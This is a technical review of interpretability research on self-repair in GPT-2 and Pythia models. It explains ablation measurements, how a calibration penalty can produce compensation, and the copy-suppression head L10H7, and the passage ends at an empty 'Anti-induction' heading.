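# Confidence-regulating components and self-repair in language models: copy-suppression heads, entropy neurons and token-frequency neurons

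## What self-repair is and how it is measured

Self-repair is the tendency of a language model to lose less performance than expected when a researcher deletes one of its parts, because later parts change what they contribute. It complicates interpretability, the field that tries to work out what the individual parts of a model do. One of the field's standard tests is to delete a part and measure the damage, and if other parts compensate for most of that damage, an important part can look unimportant. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across the effect while tracing how a small model completes one kind of sentence. Later studies found it in larger models and on ordinary text, and researchers still disagree about what causes it.

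### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Adding 0.5 to a single token's logit multiplies that token's odds by about 1.65, while adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is large when the model confidently predicts a wrong token.

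The models in question are all transformers. At each position in the text a transformer carries a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, the residual stream. It begins as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds to it. An attention head gives weights to the current and earlier positions and brings information from the heavily weighted ones into the current position. The other kind of part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in the smallest GPT-2, and each neuron computes one number from the stream and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. Since heads and neurons only ever add, the final residual stream *r* is a sum of component outputs:

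*r* = *C*₁ + *C*₂ + … + *C*ₙ

Two operations turn *r* into logits. The final LayerNorm subtracts the mean of *r*'s entries and divides by a scale *S*, which is proportional to the vector's size. The unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, then produces each token's logit. If we absorb the fixed parts of LayerNorm into the rows, the logit of token *t* is *w*ₜ · *r* / *S* plus a constant, where *w*ₜ is that token's row.

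Most of the evidence on self-repair comes from two model families. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 in four sizes, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest, GPT-2 small, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a family made for research, with eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 saved snapshots per model. All sizes were trained in the same order on the same text from the Pile, a large, mostly English public collection. The two families differ in two ways that matter for self-repair. In a GPT-2 layer, the MLP reads the stream after the attention heads have written to it. In Pythia, the heads and MLP work in parallel on the same input, so only the final LayerNorm comes after a head in the last layer. GPT-2 small also uses the same matrix for encoding tokens and for unembedding, while Pythia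 uses separate matrices. Researchers name a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 10.7 and L10H7 are the same head.

### Direct effect, ablation and the formula

Because the stream is a sum, a logit splits into one term per component. The direct effect of component *i* on token *t* is

DEᵢ = *w*ₜ · *C*ᵢ / *S*

with *S* taken from the undamaged run. It is what the component adds to the token's logit by writing straight to the output, and it leaves out anything the component achieves by supplying information to later ones. An early head can have a direct effect near zero and still be indispensable. The measure also has a blind spot. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, point out that it degrades with distance from the output, and they give this as the reason why every compensating component found before their own work sits in a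 late layer.

To measure the rest, researchers use ablation. They replace a component's output during a run, let everything after it recompute, and record the change in the logit. Three replacements are common. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, which is simple but arbitrary. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on the average output as a kind of constant, and they found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of texts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is common to it. Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different text. A single substitute can push the logits in odd directions, so experimenters average over many. None of the three removes a known amount of signal. Ahmad and colleagues describe them as uncalibrated doses whose strength depends on the data and not on the experimenter. Two studies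 that use different replacements may therefore have damaged the same head by different amounts.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, combine the two measurements into a definition:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Ignoring the final LayerNorm, the two would be equal and self-repair would be zero if no later component depended on the head. Under resample ablation, the substitute output is usually unrelated to the correct token, so ΔDE is roughly the negative of the head's original direct effect. For example, if a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and ablating it lowers the correct logit by only 0.2, self-repair is about −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

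A head that pushes against the correct token has a negative direct effect, so the formula also gives a negative number when later components repair the effect of removing it. If the head's direct effect is positive, a negative number means that the later components did worse without the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as self-repair.

### Indirect object identification

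Researchers first observed self-repair on a narrow task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The usual score is the logit difference, which for this prompt is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 for GPT-2 small over 100,000 such prompts, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

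Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads. Three name mover heads at the end of the circuit, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, attend to "Mary" from the last position and raise the logit of whatever name they attend to. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the same name and lower its logit. The researchers named these two heads negative name movers and speculated that they help the model hedge, and so avoid a high loss when it is wrong.

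Wang and colleagues ablated all three known name mover heads at once to check whether they had missed any. They used mean ablation, averaging over sentences with the same template but three unrelated names, so that the heads' outputs still carried the information that a name came next but not which name. The logit difference fell by only 5%. Downstream heads that had contributed little or almost nothing to the right answer now produced it, and Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name mover heads. The downstream negative heads also lowered the logit difference less than before, and head 10.7 now raised it slightly.

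Of the eight backup heads, four behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first mention of the subject, and one attends to the second mention and writes against it. The researchers who set the cut-off for membership, an effect above 2%, called it arbitrary. The intact model gives little indication of which heads will compensate when the name movers are ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the other 141 heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one alone, and then by how much that effect grew once the name movers were gone. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of the eight from the rest, the first ranking scored 0.60 and the second 0.94.

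### Self-repair on ordinary text

A task built from fifteen templates might be a special case. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a larger model on factual prompts, but they ablated whole layers, which is a coarse intervention, and again used only one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-1B (16 layers of 8 heads) on a million tokens of the Pile, its training data. They resample-ablated each head individually and compared its average direct effect with the average change in the correct token's logit. For many heads, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. The same held for other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Meta's LLaMA.

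Most heads do little on most tokens, so an average over all text is mostly noise. To compare heads across models, Rushing and Nanda kept only the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. On those tokens, self-repair is common in the later layers of every model they plotted, but it is partial, so ablating a head usually still worsens the prediction. These results don't describe how heads behave on typical tokens, and because direct effect misses some of what heads do, the concentration in late layers may be partly an artifact of the measure.

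Self-repair also varies widely from token to token, which averages obscure. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for several heads of Pythia-410M. Two of the heads, L22H11 and L20H6, are repaired on average, but the repair on single tokens ranges from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect. When it exceeds the direct effect, the correct logit rises after the ablation. For L20H14, they saw no clear relation between the size of the direct effect and the change in the logit, which may mean that later components restore nearly all of that head's contribution. They concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clean explanation. Ahmad and colleagues disagree and argue for one general rule.

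Someone mapping a circuit can tolerate partial self-repair. Rushing and Nanda observe that components differ so much in importance that a head can lose a good part of its measured effect and still stand out. The mapping may still wrongly exclude borderline heads and any head whose loss the rest of the model compensates for completely.

### Why shares of self-repair are hard to state

Estimates of what percentage of the damage a model repairs, and what percentage of that repair a given mechanism supplies, are not robust.

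The first problem with dividing self-repair by direct effect is that direct effects are often close to zero. If a head contributes 0.01 to a logit and the logit shifts by 0.2 for some other reason, the ratio is 2,000%, and a few such tokens can dominate an average. When Rushing and Nanda computed the unfiltered ratio for repair through the final LayerNorm, the values were too extreme to use. They therefore kept only the top 2% of tokens and clipped each token's ratio to between 0 and 100%, which gave an average of about 30% for many layers. Clipping counts every token on which the LayerNorm made matters worse as 0% and every overcorrection as 100%. They note that an average of 30% could therefore largely mean that the LayerNorm restored more than the head had contributed on 30% of tokens. They recommend treating the number as little more than a sign that the mechanism exists.

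The denominator of this number is easy to confuse. The calculation gives a share of the head's direct effect, but elsewhere in the paper Rushing and Nanda call it a share of the self-repair. If a model restored 60% of a head's direct effect and the LayerNorm supplied 30 percentage points of that, the LayerNorm's share would be 30% of the direct effect but 50% of the self-repair.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, use the second kind of denominator. They ablate the name movers in the IOI task, record how much each downstream component's contribution to the logit difference rises, and divide that rise by the sum of all the rises and falls. The two negative heads have a 39% share by this measure. The share depends on which components are included in the sum. Falls also cancel some of the rises, so the shares of the components that help can add up to more than 100%.

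Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, avoid part of the trouble by working in logits. They ablate groups of the heads that retrieve the answer in IOI. The deficit is the direct contribution removed, the harm is the resulting fall in the logit difference at the output, and repair is the deficit minus the harm. To get a fraction, they divide the average repair by the average deficit, which keeps any single prompt from making the result extremely large but hides the variation between prompts. Removing the same number of heads does different amounts of damage in different models, so they compare models at the same deficit. At a deficit of 0.5 logits, repair in Pythia-410M is about 0.55 logits, or 110%, so the logit difference ends up slightly higher than before the ablation. In Pythia-12B, the logit difference still falls by about 0.38.

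Opposing changes may still cancel in this accounting. After a deficit of about 0.85 logits in Pythia-12B, the remaining attention heads, excluding the copy-suppression heads, show a net gain of only 0.07. Yet when Gupta and colleagues froze a selected set of responding heads at their undamaged outputs, the harm grew by about 0.30. That figure includes downstream effects, so the two numbers measure slightly different things. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility, which they did not test, that opposing changes in other heads hide much of the response.

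Percentages from different studies can rarely be compared directly. For example, Wang and colleagues removed three heads together and measured the gap between two names' scores, while Rushing and Nanda removed heads one at a time and measured the score of a single correct token.

### Repair or by-product

Dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them, may contribute to self-repair in GPT-2, as Wang and colleagues guessed. On their explanation, backup heads would be spares that training created in case other heads fail. But dropout cannot explain self-repair in general, because the model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensates too and was trained without it. Rushing and Nanda also assumed at first that self-repair serves a purpose, but they grew doubtful when they found that some of it follows from the arithmetic of the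 final LayerNorm. They warn that ablation puts a model into internal states that real text may never produce.

The two groups of heads in the IOI experiment suggest different explanations of self-repair. The negative heads already lowered the answer's score before the ablation and lowered it less afterwards, which offsets some of the damage without any head taking on a new function. The backup heads look more like replacements, though Rushing and Nanda report that these same heads also move names on ordinary text without ablation. It is therefore an open question whether the compensating components exist to repair the model or have another function, such as restraining overconfident predictions, that looks like repair when an upstream component is missing.

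## How a penalty for overconfidence can lead to compensation

A component that holds back overconfident predictions lowers the training loss of an intact model, and it can also soften the effect of an ablation. Whether it softens the effect depends on how its output changes when the prediction it opposes gets weaker. A worked example with two candidate tokens and made-up numbers shows the difference.

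### Why training favors calibrated predictions

The cross-entropy loss on a single prediction is *L* = −ln *p*, measured in nats, where *p* is the model's probability for the token that came next. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit *z*ₜ of any token *t* is

∂*L*/∂*z*ₜ = *p*ₜ − *y*ₜ

where *y*ₜ is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for all others. Training therefore raises the logit of the token that occurred and lowers the rest. Over many similar contexts, the average derivative is the probability that the model gives to a token minus the frequency with which the token occurs. It is zero only when the two agree, which is the condition for calibration. If the model is overconfident, the derivative is positive and training lowers the logit.

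Suppose a model predicts that a name from earlier in the text will come next, and in similar contexts such copies are right 70% of the time. If the model gives the copy probability *p* and the only alternative 1 − *p*, its average loss is −0.7 ln *p* − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*). This loss is lowest at *p* = 70%, where it is about 0.61 nats, and rises to about 0.76 nats at 90%. The overconfident 90% prediction has a loss 0.25 nats lower than the calibrated 70% prediction when the copy is right, but 1.10 nats higher when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns from extreme confidence. Raising *p* from 90% to 99% would reduce the loss by less than 0.10 nats when the copy is right and increase it by 2.30 nats when it is wrong.

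The incentive to reduce overconfidence weakens quickly as the error shrinks, so training gains much more from removing large errors than from removing small ones. Stating 72% instead of 70% raises the loss by only 0.001 nats, so an error a tenth as large adds less than a hundredth as much to the loss.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved a general version of this argument for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose a step added after the predictor shifts its logit by an amount that depends smoothly on the logit. The predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such step would lower its average loss. If *e* is their measure of miscalibration, the best such step lowers the loss by at least 2*e*² and at most 4*e*. A perfectly calibrated model can still be far from the best possible predictor. They argue informally that a deep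 network can represent such a step with a few extra layers, so a well-trained network should already have learned it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler calculation to reach a similar conclusion for whole strings of text. It multiplies the probability of every string above a probability threshold by the same factor, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the derivative of the loss with respect to it has the same magnitude as the difference between the probability the model gives to those strings and their true share of the training distribution. If the two differ, some rescaling would lower the loss. This test uses only one threshold, so a model can pass it and still be miscalibrated elsewhere.

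Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether language models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, whatever the wording. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Models trained only to predict text were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even at a billion parameters or less. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the original and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy were fairly well calibrated, while one further trained on preferences between answers was much worse. This supports the view that the loss is responsible for the calibration. The evidence for GPT-2 and Pythia is indirect, since the main results come from newer families such as Qwen, Mistral and Llama. Calibration at the output also does not reveal which components produce it.

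A model can have a low loss and still be miscalibrated. Błasiok and colleagues give an example in which logistic regression is badly miscalibrated because its logit must be a straight-line function of its input, and a straight line cannot fit the data. Always predicting 50% would have been calibrated in that example, but at a higher loss. They also note that older image classifiers fitted small training sets so closely that their confidence was poorly calibrated on new images. This second failure is less likely in many language models because they see most of their training text only once.

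### A curb that pays for itself

With two candidate tokens, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the logits, which is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability of the answer. A probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and 70% to a gap of 0.85. If the earlier components produce a gap of 2.20 but the answer is right only 70% of the time, a later component that subtracts 1.35 lowers the average loss by 0.15 nats. Such a component can be called a curb. Its standing suppression is the amount by which it lowers the answer's logit in the undamaged model, here 1.35.

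Training could remove the same overconfidence by weakening the component that copies the name instead of adding a curb. A logit is a sum of contributions, so if the LayerNorm scale stays fixed, the derivative of the loss with respect to each contribution is the same. In the example, it averages 0.20 for the copier and for any component that opposes it. Weakening the copier by a small amount therefore lowers the loss as much as strengthening a curb by that amount. If the copier contributed 0.85 in the first place, the model would be calibrated without suppression, so there would be no suppression for an ablation to remove.

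A separate component that curbs the copier has an advantage when later layers have information that the copier lacks. Suppose the copier writes a logit gap of 2.20 in two equally common kinds of context, and its copies are right 90% of the time in one and 50% in the other. Predicting 70% everywhere is calibrated on average and gives an average loss of 0.61 nats. A later component that can tell the contexts apart, and cancels the gap only where copies are right half the time, lowers the average loss to 0.51 nats, even though average calibration doesn't require it. A curbing component found in a trained model might therefore have formed because it makes predictions more accurate in particular contexts. McDougall and colleagues say they do not know why the negative heads form.

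### What happens when the signal shrinks

Suppose now that an ablation halves the upstream gap, from 2.20 to 1.10. The direct effect removed is 1.10. Three different curbs could all have subtracted 1.35 before the ablation:

- A fixed curb always subtracts 1.35.
- A proportional curb subtracts 61% of the gap that it receives.
- A threshold curb subtracts 1.35 if the gap is above 1.5, and otherwise nothing.

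| After halving the upstream gap | Fixed | Proportional | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining suppression | 1.35 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Final gap (0.85 before) | −0.25 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| Change in the final gap | −1.10 | −0.42 | +0.25 |
| Self-repair | 0 | 0.67 | 1.35 |
| Probability of the copy (70% before) | 44% | 60% | 75% |

Rounding makes some of these sums differ by 0.01. With the fixed curb, the whole loss of 1.10 reaches the output, and the copy falls below its rival. With the proportional curb, only about 0.42 reaches the output. The other 0.67 is self-repair, and it comes entirely from release, the fall in standing suppression when the suppressed signal weakens. The proportional curb applies the same rule to a smaller input, so it doesn't need to detect damage or change its function. Rushing and Nanda use the same arithmetic to explain how a later component can cancel part of an earlier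 one's effect. If an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds with −0.7*x*, zero-ablating the early component lowers the logit by only 0.3*x*.

In general, if a curb subtracts *c*(*u*) from an upstream gap *u*, an ablation that reduces the gap by *d* releases

*c*(*u*) − *c*(*u* − *d*)

Standing suppression is the level of *c* at the original signal, while repair depends on how much *c* changes as the signal falls. A curb can therefore be strong in the intact model but repair nothing if *c* stays constant as the signal falls.

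Training on varied text somewhat constrains this change, because the text produces copy signals of many strengths. A model is calibrated at every strength only if the final gap matches the actual odds that a copy of that strength is right. The last row of the table gives the accuracy at which each curb would be calibrated. For half-strength copies, the proportional curb is calibrated if they are right 60% of the time, and the fixed curb if they are right 44% of the time. The threshold curb would need them to be right 75% of the time, which is more often than full-strength copies are. If stronger copies are right more often than weaker ones, a calibrated final gap rises with the signal, so weakening the signal always lowers the gap and repair is at most partial.

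A curb that varies with the model's confidence also needs access to that confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small added circuit can make such corrections if it receives the model's confidence in its most likely answer. When models reason step by step before answering a mathematics problem, they often cannot predict their final answer at the start, and they are poorly calibrated even if they were trained only on text. To test this explanation, the team trained small add-ons to predict the distribution of a model's answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted well were also better calibrated. Predicting a single token is less of a problem, because earlier layers may already have written a provisional prediction into the residual stream, where a later component can read it.

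### Conditions for repair

A confidence-regulating component can repair an ablation only if it lies downstream of the ablated component, which depends on the architecture as well as the layer number. In GPT-2, a layer's MLP receives the output of that layer's attention heads, so a confidence-regulating component in the last MLP could compensate for an ablated last-layer head. This could not happen in Pythia, where the heads and MLP of each layer run in parallel.

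The curb also has to read the ablated signal, or something that changes with it; a correlation on ordinary text is not enough. Rushing and Nanda describe a case in which a third component, further upstream, drives both a positive component and the one that opposes it. Suppose both respond separately to the repetition of a name. Their outputs would rise and fall together on natural text, and the model could be perfectly calibrated. Yet if a researcher ablated the positive component, the opposing one would go on subtracting as much as before, like the fixed curb in the example. Calibration pressure cannot distinguish this arrangement from one in which the opposing component reads the positive one's output, because both give the same predictions on all the training text. Only an intervention can distinguish them. McDougall and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the negative heads do respond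 to the output of the name movers.

Finally, the curb has to act on the logits that the researcher measures. A component could correct the example's overconfidence by adding 1.35 to the rival token's logit instead of subtracting 1.35 from the copied token's. If it added less after an ablation, the repair would appear in the logit difference between those two tokens, but not in the correct token's own logit or in its difference from any other wrong token.

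Even a curb that meets these conditions may behave differently under ablation, because training shaped its response only to the weak signals that occur in natural text. For example, zero ablation may remove other information that affects how much the curb subtracts.

### Testable predictions

If self-repair happens because a component suppresses the answer less after the ablation, that component must already suppress the answer in the intact model. A backup head that contributes nothing before the ablation and promotes the answer afterwards does not fit this description. Finding that a component suppresses the answer does not establish that it contributes to self-repair. To test this, researchers can hold the component's output at its value in the intact model while they ablate the upstream component. This should remove the suppressing component's share of the repair.

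If a curb can only relax to zero, it cannot contribute more repair than the suppression it normally applies. For example, if a model's curbs together subtract 1.35 and the measured repair is 2.00, at least 0.65 must come from elsewhere. This limit does not hold if a curb changes sign and begins to support the answer. Ahmad and colleagues report that some components do this when the upstream signal is disturbed strongly enough.

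Repair by this route should usually be partial. A proportional curb repairs the same fraction of the removed signal that it normally cancels, 61% in the example, so the repaired amount should grow in proportion to the signal removed. A threshold curb would instead release its suppression all at once. A higher score for the answer after the ablation, as happens on some individual tokens, would suggest that the curb responds steeply or that another mechanism is involved.

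Models that suppress the answer less before ablation should recover less through weakened suppression after equal damage, provided that their suppressing components respond to the signal in the same way. Pythia-410M recovers much more of a small deficit on the IOI task than Pythia-12B. If weakened suppression explains the difference, the components in Pythia-410M should either suppress the answer more strongly before ablation or lose a larger share of their suppression afterwards. Even then, a weakening of suppression in proportion to the signal could not account for all of the repair in Pythia-410M, which slightly exceeds the deficit.

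## Copy-suppression heads: how they find and lower a predicted token

Head L10H7 of GPT-2 small is one of the two negative heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. McDougall and colleagues studied the head on ordinary text and found that most of its behavior is what they call copy suppression. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. Copy suppression also covers the head's behavior on the IOI task, because the correct name has already appeared in the prompt and earlier layers predict it.

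### From an early prediction to a lower logit

The prompt "All's fair in love and" should continue with "war". But most words are more likely to occur in a text that already contains them, and in GPT-2 small the layers before attention head L10H7 predict a second "love". The residual stream at "and" carries this prediction. L10H7 attends strongly to the earlier "love" and adds a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love". This lowers the logit of "love", so "war" gains probability even if its own logit stays the same. Without the head, the model continues the phrase with "love".

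Similar cases occur in OpenWebText, an open-source reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", for example, the early layers predict "Adobe" yet again, and by lowering it the head favors the correct "passwords". To find out how typical such cases are, McDougall and colleagues ranked completions by how much the loss rose when they mean-ablated the head. The top 5% accounted for half of the head's total benefit. They sampled from this group and counted a completion as copy suppression if an earlier token in the text met three conditions:

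- It was among the ten most likely next tokens according to the stream entering the head.
- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled completions. The first condition relies on the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to an intermediate stream as if it were the final one.

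Most of the head's benefit comes from what it writes directly to the logits, so describing that direct effect explains most of what the head does for the model. When the researchers ablated only this direct path, the average loss rose by 0.0102 nats from about 3.03, a small increase of about a third of 1%. When they ablated only the paths through later components, the loss rose by 0.0016 nats, and up to half of that increase came through L11H10, the other negative head.

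### Output side: the attended token loses

Two matrices determine what an attention head does. The query-key matrix, W_QK, sets how much attention the current position, called the destination, gives to each earlier position, called a source. The output-value matrix, W_OV, sets what the head then writes. If *a*ₛ is the attention weight on source *s* and *x*ₛ is the normalized stream there, the head adds

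Σₛ *a*ₛ W_OV *x*ₛ

to the stream at the destination. Researchers call the two halves of this computation the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They can examine each half through the weights alone, without running the model on any text.

For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues assumed that the head puts all its attention on one source, and that the stream there represents a single token *t* by a vector *e*ₜ. Apart from the LayerNorm scale, the head then adds

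*w*ᵤ · W_OV *e*ₜ

to the logit of any token *u*, where *w*ᵤ is that token's row of the unembedding. Computing this number for every pair of tokens gives a large square matrix. Each column lists what happens to all the logits when the head attends to one particular token, and the diagonal entry is the effect on that token itself. For 84.70% of the tokens in the vocabulary, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, which has roughly 50,000 entries. For 98.86% it is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "that" and "the".

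The result depends on the choice of *e*ₜ. McDougall and colleagues used what they call the token's effective embedding, which is the first MLP's output when it is given the token's embedding, with attention switched off so that no other token can influence it. They did not use the embedding itself, the vector with which the stream begins, because GPT-2 small seems to stop using it almost immediately. When they deleted the embedding from the stream just after the first MLP, the average loss over 3,000 documents fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044 nats. Later layers evidently recognize tokens by what the first MLP has written.

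Results on real text are similar but noisier. In 78.24% of the pairs of positions in OpenWebText where the head's attention weight exceeded 10%, the source token was among the ten tokens that the head lowered most.

The token that the head lowers most is often a variant of the source token. In 42% of the pairs, the source token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but not first. In 90% of these cases, the most suppressed token was another form of the same word, differing in capitalization, a leading space, a plural ending, verb form or how the tokenizer had split the word. In a passage about "America's private prisons", for example, the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison". Similar words have similar vectors, so lowering one will lower the others to some extent. McDougall and colleagues doubt that similarity explains the whole effect, because the average cosine similarity in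 these cases was only 0.52, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. They suggest that the head performs semantic copy suppression, lowering a whole group of related tokens.

### Attention side: the predicted token draws the head

The attention that a source receives depends on a score, *x* · W_QK *x*ₛ, where *x* is the normalized stream at the destination. A softmax over all the sources turns the scores into weights. To test what raises the score, McDougall and colleagues replaced *x* with *w*ᵤ, the direction in which a prediction of token *u* points, and *x*ₛ with the effective embedding of token *t*:

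*w*ᵤ · W_QK *e*ₜ

If the head performs copy suppression, a prediction of "love" should give the token "love" a higher score than any other token. The predicted token does score highest for 95.72% of the vocabulary. The effective embedding matters here too. When the test includes the head's bias terms, the matching token's median rank is 1 with the effective embedding and 166 with the raw embedding.

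The high scores might also arise because the head simply compares the current token with earlier ones and attends to repeats. Such a head would attend from "and" to an earlier "and", whatever the model was predicting. It could still score highly because GPT-2 small embeds and unembeds tokens with the same matrix, which makes the vector for predicting "love" nearly the same as the vector for having just read "love". As a control, the researchers kept the effective embedding as the key and replaced *w*ᵤ in the query with the same embedding, which represents a token the model has just read. The matching token then ranked far lower, with a median rank worse than 60.

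Head L3H0, which is known to attend to duplicates of the current token, shows the opposite pattern. Its median rank is 2 when the query represents the current token and about 1,900 when the query represents a prediction. The name movers have a median rank no better than 561 with any combination of vectors. The tests therefore distinguish L10H7 from both heads that detect repeats and heads that copy.

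Because the attention score is a product, a stronger prediction in the residual stream should draw more attention. McDougall and colleagues tested this on IOI prompts by adding scaled copies of the output of name mover head 9.9 to the stream from which the negative heads compute their queries. Attention to the correct name rose with the scale, and it also rose when they added only the part of the output along that name's unembedding direction. Suppression therefore weakens as the upstream signal weakens, which is a central condition for self-repair. McDougall and colleagues do not explain precisely when or how strongly the negative heads suppress a token in a given context, so the exact relation between signal and suppression on ordinary text is unknown.

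### The copy-suppression-preserving ablation

Both weight tests use idealized inputs, with one token at the source and one prediction at the destination. To measure how much of the head's behavior on real text the rule covers, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved. The procedure, at each position, is as follows:

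1. Split the head's output into one vector per source token, each already multiplied by its attention weight.
2. Use the logit lens on the stream entering the head to find how probable each source token is as the next token. Keep the vectors from the 5% of source tokens with the highest probability, and replace the other vectors with their averages.
3. Project each remaining vector onto the unembedding direction of its own source token. Discard everything that points in other directions, and discard the projection as well if it would raise the token's logit.
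4. Compute the model's new probabilities and compare them with the original ones.

In the running example, the head's output at "and" shrinks to little more than a push against "love".

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the original distribution over next tokens and π′ the distribution after the ablation, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of π ln(π/π′), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. As a baseline, the researchers mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect. The share of the head's effect that copy suppression explains is then

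1 − (average divergence with copy suppression kept) / (average divergence with the head's direct effect ablated)

A score of 100% would mean that copy suppression is all the head does to the output, and 0% would mean that keeping only copy suppression is no better than deleting the head's direct effect. L10H7 scores 76.9%. For the 1% of completions where the full ablation changed the output most, the score was 88.1%.

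Steps 2 and 3 can also run separately. The attention filter alone preserves 95.2% of the effect, and the projection alone preserves 81.1%. Almost all of the head's effect therefore comes from tokens that the model is already predicting, and most of the shortfall comes from output in directions other than the source token's own. Some of that output probably suppresses related word forms, because the projection keeps the output along the "prisons" direction but discards most of what the head writes specifically against "prison".

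The 76.9% measures how much of L10H7's own influence on the output follows the copy-suppression rule. Unlike the 39% for the IOI task, it is not a share of self-repair, because the experiment leaves everything upstream of the head intact.

### How the score depends on the measure

KL divergence gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Suppose the head halves a token's probability from 0.02% to 0.01%. The divergence hardly changes, but if that token comes next, the loss rises by 0.69 nats. The preserving ablation discards many such changes because it keeps suppression only where the token is already likely. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two measures based on the loss.

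Copy suppression explains 82% of the head's effect when measured by the net change in loss, slightly more than by KL divergence. But errors in opposite directions cancel in the net change. If the ablation raises the loss by 0.3 nats on one token and lowers it by 0.3 on another, the net change is zero, even though both predictions changed. Copy suppression explains only 45% of the effect when measured by the absolute change in loss, which counts both errors in full. It thus accounts for most of the head's average benefit but less than half of its effect on individual predictions. The score is again higher where the head matters most, reaching 73.3% in the most extreme percentile.

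The head worsens the prediction on almost as many completions as it improves, which helps explain the gap. Its average benefit is the net of these gains and losses. Most heads in layers 9 to 11 also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions, and heads L8H10 and L9H5 do so on a majority, even though their average effect is beneficial.

The procedure also preserves much of what other heads do. When the researchers applied it to every head in layers 9 to 11, L10H7 had the highest score, but many others scored above 50%. A score of 50% is therefore weak evidence that a head performs copy suppression, and L10H7's 76.9% should be compared with those scores, not with zero. The case for L10H7 depends on the weight tests as well as the ablation.

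### What else is in the query

The attention filter keeps the head's real attention weights and discards only the contributions from tokens that the model doesn't predict. Its score of 95.2% shows that the head's effect comes from predicted tokens, but not that the head attends to those tokens because the model predicts them.

In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention weights, calculating each source token's score from only the part of the destination stream along that token's unembedding direction. They did not change the output side. This preserved 25% of the head's effect, and the worst failures often involved proper nouns. The figure rose to 61% when they included the directions of all related word forms in the query and used separate text to fit a scaling factor and an offset for every token in the vocabulary.

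In 57 of 6,000 cases, the KL divergence was still at least 0.1, and in 39 of those 57 the head attended most to a capitalized word. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their approximation misses some copy suppression, not that the head has an unrelated second function. This is plausible, but the 61% result relies on fitted factors and offsets, so it is a less direct test of the original claim than the 25% result.

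The account of the source side is also incomplete, because the effective embedding simplifies what the head reads there. In the completions where the head helps most, the two tokens with the highest attention (excluding the start-of-text marker) receive an average weight of 0.21. When the researchers kept only the part of each source vector along the effective embedding, the median weight fell by 0.09. Using a richer vector, computed by letting the earlier layers attend only to the token itself and the start marker, reduced the drop to 0.06.

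On IOI prompts, the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 supply most of the signal that makes L10H7 attend to the correct name. The part of their output outside the name's unembedding direction contributes slightly more to the head's attention than the part along it. McDougall and colleagues do not know what this other part represents. On ordinary text, they found few cases in which the other directions alone were enough to keep the head attending, as they would be if it had a separate reason to attend.

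This matters for repair because ablating a name mover removes both parts of its output, and the resulting loss of suppression may not be proportional to the drop in the name's logit.

### Anti-induction

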